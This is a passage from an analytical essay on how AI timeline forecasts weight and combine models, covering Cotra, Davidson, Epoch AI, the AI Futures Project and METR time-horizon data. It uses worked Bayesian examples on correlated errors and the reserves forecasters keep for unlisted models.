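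The last row is a catch-all, and Cotra thought a weight of 25% would also be defensible, but not 50% or more. The timeline calculation assumes that TAI will not arrive this century if the catch-all is right. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the full model gives a 78% chance of TAI by 2100. Raising the catch-all's weight to 25% and shrinking the other weights in proportion would reduce that chance to 65%.

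Cotra has since moved to much earlier dates. The 2020 model gave about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that these were close to Cotra's overall views at the time. The update raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because training with short horizons looked more promising and partly because Cotra lowered the bar for calling AI transformative. By March 2026, Cotra had joined METR, which measures AI capabilities, and reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software engineering forecasts made in January 2026 already looked much too conservative. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited the 2020 report with anticipating the AI boom but found its date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It placed most current estimates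 between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Davidson's formal update

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), also written for Open Philanthropy, came closest to BMA. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they have been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and know only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not arrived.

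Each of Davidson's models treats AI research as a series of trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first trial. Suppose each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is $1/\gamma$. With Davidson's usual setting for how quickly the model learns from failure, the probability of $n$ years without AGI is

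$$p(\text{no AGI in } n \text{ years} \mid \gamma) = \frac{\gamma - 1}{\gamma - 1 + n}$$

For the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, a model with a first-trial probability of 1/100 has a marginal likelihood of 99/163, or 0.61, and a model with 1/1,000 has one of 999/1,063, or 0.94. If the two models start with equal weights, Bayes' rule updates those weights to 39% and 61%. The table shows this case and three others from Davidson's report.

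| First-trial probabilities, equally weighted in 1956 | Weights in 2020 | AGI by 2036, weights unchanged | AGI by 2036, weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 7.4%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |

Davidson argues that leaving the weights unchanged makes a forecaster inconsistent. In the first row, someone with equal weights in 1956 would give AGI a 4.4% chance of arriving by 2036 if it had not arrived by 2020. If the same person still uses equal weights in 2020, the forecast becomes 5.2%, even though the 4.4% already assumed that AGI would not arrive by then. Davidson also warns against giving a model a low initial weight because it predicted early AGI, since the update would then count the same evidence twice.

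The central estimate starts with a weight of 30% on each of three ways of counting trials (by calendar years, by growth in research effort and by growth in computation) and 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson says these initial weights were "set using intuition". After Bayes' rule updates them, the estimate gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. More cautious and more aggressive inputs, including different weights, give 1% and 18%.

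Davidson also uses the updated weights to check the models. If "AGI is impossible" starts with a weight of 20% and the other 80% goes to a model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failure to build AGI by 2020 raises the weight on impossibility only to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight rises to 67%. Davidson finds such a large shift implausible and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

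Davidson says a model's weight should be proportional to "my confidence that it is correct". The weight on the statement that AGI is impossible is literally a credence. The weights on the other models are less literally credences, because Davidson argues that the framework is useful even if AI research is not a series of trials. Two models with different first-trial probabilities are better read as two opinions about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

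The 8% was meant as a starting point, because the calculation ignores everything AI systems have achieved. If the calculation accounts for AGI not having arrived by 2025, Davidson's central estimate falls to 4.6%. Progress in AI moved Cotra's forecasts in the opposite direction.

### Epoch AI's staff weights

In January 2023, Epoch AI reviewed published timelines and asked eight staff members to weight five models. The table gives each model's probability of TAI or AGI by 2050, along with the average and range of the weights the staff gave it.

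| Model | By 2050 | Average weight | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Rate of major AI insights | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Emulating a human brain in software | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

The combined probability by 2050 ranges from 16% to 41%, depending on whose weights are applied to the probabilities in the table. Epoch AI's own average, calculated from smooth curves fitted to each model's forecast, is 27%.

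Epoch AI asked the staff how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be "essentially accurate", which sounds like asking for a credence. But it warns readers not to take the results as exact credences, and describes them as a rough guide to the models' "relative trustworthiness". To justify the average, it goes back to treating each weight as a proxy for the probability that the model's assumptions hold. It multiplies each weight by the probability of TAI under those assumptions and adds up the results.

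That sum is valid if exactly one set of assumptions holds, which is doubtful for these five models. Engineers could learn to emulate a brain even if Cotra's estimates are right, and Epoch AI suggests treating the emulation forecast as a latest date in case other approaches fail. Davidson's model differs from Cotra's mainly in the evidence it uses. The weights also have to sum to one, which hides any doubt about whether the list includes an accurate model. A person who thought three models had a 20%, 10% and 10% chance of being accurate would give them weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same as someone who was sure that one of them was right.

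Epoch AI handled forecasts by people separately. Its staff weighted five of them by how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated, and gave the most weight, 0.40, to a team called Samotsvety. They then averaged the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, reasoning that these forecasts already reflected everything the forecasters knew. With equal weights, forecasts of 1% and 50% combine to 25.5% when averaged as probabilities, but only 9% when averaged as log odds. Epoch AI notes that its combined timelines depend even more on the averaging method than on the weights.

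### AI 2027 and its successor

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, estimates when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models extends METR's trend in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human.

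Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities to three patterns of time horizon growth, before accounting for AI speeding up the research. In the exponential pattern, every doubling takes equally long. In the superexponential pattern, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential pattern it takes 10% more. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 15 minutes to 10 working years, Lifland's median requirement, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

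| Growth | Lifland | Jurkovic | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 40% | About 3 years |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | About 6 years |
| Subexponential | 10% | 10% | About 14 years |

These weights are credences about the world, and the three patterns cover every steady trend, since doublings must get faster, get slower or stay the same. But a single exact rate of change represents each pattern, so a forecaster could be right that growth is speeding up and still be far off on the date.

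Lifland and Jurkovic support the superexponential pattern with METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months from 2024, compared with every seven months over 2019–2025 as a whole. The recent figure rests on few data points. They also suggest that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than from one-day to two-day tasks. They rely on judgement informed by past data rather than a formal fit.

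For its later model, the project added the argument that an AI able to beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must reach infinity in finite time. In the superexponential pattern above, it does so after 45 months. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called such curves "unphysical" and thought an exponential trend was the better default.

The time-horizon model gave Lifland a median of 2027, and the other model, which starts from progress on a research benchmark, gave 2028. Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than both. No weighted average of the two models could produce this, because the median of such an average always lies between the two models' medians. Lifland was also giving some weight to possibilities outside both models.

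Later corrections supported that caution. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing errors and weaknesses found by two outside critics moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The project defended publishing imperfect models by arguing that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

A new model replaced the old one at the end of 2025. It forecasts a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

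The project's mid-2026 forecast is a weighted mixture. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes three ways of estimating how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder requires. They extrapolate, respectively, time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up that company's programmers. Each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods.

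Uplift gets the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an automated coder. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift would then take about 21 months to reach 20, his estimate for an automated coder. The results also depend less on whether growth is superexponential. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that disagreement about this can lead to vastly different predictions from time horizons.

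The three methods all estimate the same input to the same model, so all three could be roughly right. This affects how much confidence a forecaster should gain when the methods agree, as they did for Kokotajlo. Suppose each method gives the same central date with a standard deviation of two years. If only one method can be right, the mixture also has a standard deviation of two years, so the agreement adds no confidence. If the methods are independent measurements of the same date, combining them reduces the standard deviation to about 1.2 years. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views when they chose the parameters, which would make the methods less independent than they look.

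The other two forecasters adjusted the mixture for what it might leave out. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, noting that the earlier overall median of 2030 now looks better than the old model's December 2028. Brendan Halstead reduced the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His changes have about the same effect as reserving 11% to 14% for a catch-all in which the milestone comes after 2035. That is close to the 10% Cotra reserved in 2020.

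### Credences or degrees of trust

The table sorts the forecasts by how people set the weights and what they take them to mean.

| Forecast | What gets a weight | How people set the weights | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Six ranges of training computation, and none of them | Judgement, after a rough Bayesian cut | Credence that the range is right |
| Davidson | Rules for updating on failure, and AGI being impossible | Judgement, then Bayes' rule | Confidence that the rule is correct |
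| Epoch AI | Five separate models | Average of eight people's judgements | Trustworthiness, as a proxy for credence |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Three patterns of growth | Judgement, informed by recent trends | Credence that growth follows the pattern |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Three ways of estimating one input | Each forecaster's judgement | Trust in the method, with a hedge for errors |

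None of these forecasts asks which listed model is closest to the truth, though Epoch AI's "essentially accurate" comes near it.

One advantage of reading the weights as credences is that other people can dispute them. Someone who expects time horizons to grow exponentially can argue that 45% on superexponential growth is too high, and METR's next measurements will help show who is right. Reading the weights this way also justifies averaging the probabilities, provided that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Cotra's catch-all and the three growth patterns partly meet those conditions.

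On the other view, a weight is a judgement about how far to rely on a method. In a 2013 blog post, "Model combination and adjustment", Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended combining several models, giving more weight to the more trustworthy ones, and then adjusting the result for what they all leave out. Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments follow the same pattern. These weights set how much each model contributes to the combined forecast, so the forecaster does not have to believe that any of the models is true.

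Muehlhauser's post links to the paper by Monteith and colleagues, and the discussion took up the paper's point that BMA assumes a single correct model. A forecaster can allow for that possibility while still blending, because a single model is a blend with all the weight on one member. Anyone who suspects that one model is right can give these single-model blends extra prior weight. But Monteith and colleagues could test their blends on thousands of cases with known answers, which nobody can do for hand-chosen weights on timeline models.

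Weights that express trust can also be hard for other people to interpret. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a post that uses Cotra's model, changes the weights on the anchors to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out. It therefore tells readers to ignore the individual weights and look only at the final distribution. A reader who disagrees with that distribution cannot tell whether the disagreement is about training computation or about pandemics.

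A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the 2020 report, thinks it is a mistake to average Cotra's framework with other models, such as an extrapolation of economic growth. The commenter thinks forecasters should instead start from Cotra's model, extend it to cover whatever they think it lacks, such as limits on data, and adjust for the rest. This resembles statisticians' option of replacing separate models with a larger one. It works only if the larger model can accommodate the other views, and the commenter argues that Cotra's can because it assumes so little.

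On either reading, weights set by hand do not concentrate on one model as data arrive, because they change only when someone changes them. Cotra's report still gives the medium-horizon hypothesis 30%, regardless of what companies have learned about training since 2020, and Cotra explained a change of mind in separate posts. The AI Futures Project now plans to revise its forecasts every quarter.

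## What updating would do to AI timeline weights

A forecaster who has set weights by hand could use Bayes' rule to update them as new AI systems come out. The following example is invented, but it uses the standard calculation.

Two models predict the length of the tasks each new AI system will complete, measured by how long they take a human. Model B predicts faster growth than model A. It gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, while A gives 15%. With a weight of 50% on each model, the averaged forecast is 37.5%.

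Companies then release six systems, and all six complete longer tasks than either model predicted. A is too low by 0.5 doublings each time, so the tasks are about 41% longer than it predicted. B is too low by 0.3 doublings, or about 23%. Both models treat their errors as independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. Each release therefore adds this much to the log odds for B:

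$$\frac{0.5^2 - 0.3^2}{2 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.89$$

Six releases add 5.33 to the natural log odds for B, bringing the odds to about 207 to 1. B's weight rises from 50% to 99.5%, although B was wrong every time.

The table shows how the result changes if the six releases count as only two independent observations or if the models assume larger errors.

| Independent observations | Assumed standard deviation | Weight on B | Averaged forecast for 2030 |
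|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 86% | 53.5% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 79% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 61% | 42.4% |

Six releases provide as much evidence as two independent ones if the errors for any two of them have a correlation of 0.4. In general, $n$ equal misses with correlation $\rho$ provide as much evidence as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, that number stays below 2.5 for any $n$. If the misses stayed the same size, B's weight would level off at about 90%, however many systems companies released.

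### Few measurements with shared errors

Real measurements of task length have both problems. METR estimates each system's time horizon at a 50% success rate from a suite of about 230 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 0.5 doublings, well above the 0.3 in the example.

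Most of this uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. Because the systems attempt the same tasks, an unrepresentative task can push several results in the same direction. METR calculates each system's interval separately, so the intervals do not show how correlated the errors are. A few tasks can change an estimate a lot. Removing the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top system in March 2026, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. That difference of 0.7 doublings is larger than either model's miss in the example.

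Growth rates are less exposed to some of these errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error shared across tasks shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if stronger human testers did the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test. Changing the tasks can also change the slope. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

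Forecasters usually build their models from this same series, so they risk counting the data twice. If an analyst adds a fast-growth model to the list because recent systems did unusually well, those systems cannot also count as evidence for it. Only later releases can, and perhaps only a handful of those set a new record each year.

### An arrival happens only once

The milestone in the example has a single arrival date, which is too little data for stacking. If a forecaster stacked the two models in 2030 on whether the milestone had arrived, all the weight would go to the model that had given the outcome the higher probability. That would be B if the milestone had arrived and A if it had not.

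Updating by Bayes' rule would change the weights less sharply. Arrival by 2030 is four times as likely under B as under A, so it would raise B's weight from 50% to 80%. No arrival by 2030 is about twice as likely under A as under B, so it would raise A's weight from 50% to 68%.

But if the forecaster had already updated on the six releases without discounting them, B would have 99.5% of the weight at the start of 2030, and would still have 99% if the milestone had not arrived. The six short-range measurements would have changed the weights far more than the outcome the forecaster wanted to predict.

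### Similar short-range forecasts, different dates

Task-length measurements arrive more often than milestones, so they are the natural data for updating the weights. However, two growth curves can fit them almost equally well and still imply very different dates.

If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, Lifland and Jurkovic's exponential pattern reaches tasks of ten working years in about six years, and their superexponential pattern does so in about three. The table shows the gap between the two predictions along the way. The last column gives the average log odds that one measurement with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings would add in favor of the correct pattern.

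| Months from the start | Gap in doublings | Average log odds from one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 1.90 | 20 |

A measurement at six months provides almost no evidence about which pattern is right. A measurement at 24 months would show which one is, but only about a year before the superexponential pattern ends. In practice the evidence would arrive even later, because the analyst also has to estimate the first doubling time, and an exponential curve with slightly faster doublings looks much like the early part of a superexponential one.

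Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most thorough formal comparison so far, ran into this difficulty. It fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On that scale a steady exponential is a straight line, and the fastest of the eight curves reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored its predictions mainly over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated both steps.

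On three of the four measures, including METR's, a single steady trend did worse than alternatives that accelerate. The best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But several other accelerating curves did well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not identify a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

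This is good evidence that growth sped up, but weak evidence about how it will continue. The steeper line for reasoning models continues at a constant rate, while other curves keep accelerating. A forecaster who turned these curves' six-month scores into posterior weights might put 99% on one curve, and a few more releases could reverse the ranking. The ranking has already changed once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential trend fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

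A new measurement can count heavily against a particular curve. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (4 February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had passed its fastest point in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at that point. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so the implied ceiling was probably around four or five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results 16 days after the paper's date. Even without the public tasks, the model's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, well above that ceiling. The paper had left open whether progress would level off, but a forecaster who had given this exact curve substantial weight should have cut that weight sharply.

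Growth curves differ most at long task lengths, which are also the hardest to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The systems were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

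The date of a milestone may depend more on real research work than on tasks a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on such work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, which at four months per doubling would delay a milestone by about 21 months, or more if, as Naam argues, the gap is growing. A model can therefore receive a high weight for predicting benchmark results and still be badly wrong about the date.

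### Updating on METR's findings at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR gave forecasters a different kind of evidence, an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. METR staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Other analysis choices gave estimates of the speedup from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the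 estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project used these findings to update its timeline model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched this figure. This filtering is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of one for the futures that match and zero for the rest. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

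The answer depended on which data the filter used. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the futures that matched both figures had slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters ended up expecting the milestone in 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

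A strict filter also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. A looser filter would keep more of the slower futures and probably move the forecast less.

The evidence also has more than one explanation. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, that improvement in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while improvement in Anthropic's had not. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be the same one-off change arriving later, in which case growth would continue at the new rate instead of speeding up further. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted quite well. dprkay also read two of the unreleased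 models on the graph as versions of public models released on the same dates, so even the number of separate data points is uncertain.

METR may have had good reasons to prefer its own explanation, but readers cannot check most of them. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside forecaster therefore has to judge how likely METR would have been to reach its conclusion under each growth hypothesis, which is much less precise than scoring six task lengths.

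### When all the forecasts miss on the same side

Before METR's report, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026, so no weighted average of them could have reached 4%.

The invented example has the same limitation. Both models predict shorter tasks than the new systems complete, so every blend of their predictions is too low by 0.3 to 0.5 doublings. The error is smallest, at 0.3 doublings, with all the weight on B.

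Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found this pattern on a larger scale in 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to reach a three-hour horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but it did in April.

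Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Giving the two trends equal weight would produce much the same forecast. More weight on the faster trend would have helped, and Todd reports better forecasts after making that correction by the end of 2025. But Todd had also given too little weight to further acceleration, which neither trend included.

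The errors went in both directions. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. If a forecaster's list had included those views as well as the slower ones, reweighting could have moved the average close to what happened.

Some median forecasts were close. Epoch AI checked predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median for FrontierMath was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's longer-range misses also probably share a cause, the faster trend after 2024, so a dozen of them are not a dozen independent reasons to expect the next forecast to be too slow.

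### Whether to treat the weights as credences

The case for updating is strongest when the weights are credences in growth hypotheses. Rival growth hypotheses exclude each other, and if they also cover every possibility, Bayes' rule is the right way to shift weight between them. A forecaster who leaves the weights unchanged ignores relevant evidence. As Todd's experience shows, someone who still gave equal weight to the pre-2024 trend in 2026 would have been defending a forecast that the data had clearly contradicted.

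Yet the calculation usually tests something narrower than the hypothesis. If a model in which each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last predicts badly, growth may still be speeding up at another rate. The forecaster can reduce this problem by spreading each hypothesis's prior over a range of rates, though the weights then depend on how wide that range is.

Another objection is that evidence about one step in a forecast may not apply to the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's findings to calculate that researchers at Anthropic might be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that the findings are about the automation of AI research,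 not about whether automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines often expect that later step to be slow, for example because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to the acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took a position between these two. He updated strongly towards full automation of AI research arriving sooner, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. This seems the better way to use the evidence, because raising a single weight on a "fast" model would have raised both probabilities, although METR measured something much closer to the automation of research than to the acceleration after it.

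The objections are reasons to update less than the standard formula suggests, and on narrower statements, but not to leave the weights unchanged. In the invented example, 86% and 61% are both defensible, and both are higher than the original 50%.

### What a forecaster can do

Before updating, a forecaster should write down the claim that each weight is a credence in. "Model B is right" is too vague to test, but new measurements can directly test a claim like "The time horizon on METR's tasks will double in less than four months on average through 2027." The probability that the milestone follows once horizons reach a certain length should be a separate number, with its own evidence.

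The forecaster should then discount the data for shared errors. One way is to estimate the correlation between errors and use the smaller number of independent observations it implies, as in the example. Another is to resample the tasks. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so the forecaster could draw a random set of task families, recalculate every system's horizon on that set, update the weights, and repeat this many times. Using the same set for every system preserves the errors they share. If B gets 99% of the weight in some resamples and 20% in others, the forecaster should not report 99%. The assumed standard deviation should come from each model's past errors in predicting new releases, not from how closely it fits the data used to build it.

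The forecaster must also give some probability to models that are not on the list and decide what those models would predict. Suppose B has 86% of the weight among the listed models, and their averaged forecast is 53.5% by 2030. The forecaster then reserves 20% of the total probability for unlisted models. If these mostly involve hidden obstacles, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, the overall forecast falls to about 45%. If they mostly involve faster kinds of growth, with an 80% chance, it rises to about 59%. This choice moves the forecast by 14 percentage points, more than twice the effect of raising B's weight from 86% to 99.5%.

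Cotra, Lifland and Halstead all made allowances of this kind, and all of them moved dates later. Hidden obstacles are a good reason for caution, but the forecasts that missed in 2025 and 2026 were mostly too slow, so the reserve should include faster growth too.

Finally, the forecaster should check how well each model predicts in absolute terms. In the example, each of B's six misses is one standard deviation, which is ordinary. But all six are on the same side, which would happen only one time in 32 if the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low. Strongly correlated errors would make this less surprising, but would also weaken the evidence for B over A.

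If the misfit looks real, the forecaster needs a new model. Raising all of B's predictions by 0.3 doublings would give a model C that matches the six releases exactly and beats B by about 20 to 1 on them. But those releases cannot count in C's favour, because the forecaster built C to fit them. Until the next systems come out, C's weight should depend on how plausible the forecaster finds it.
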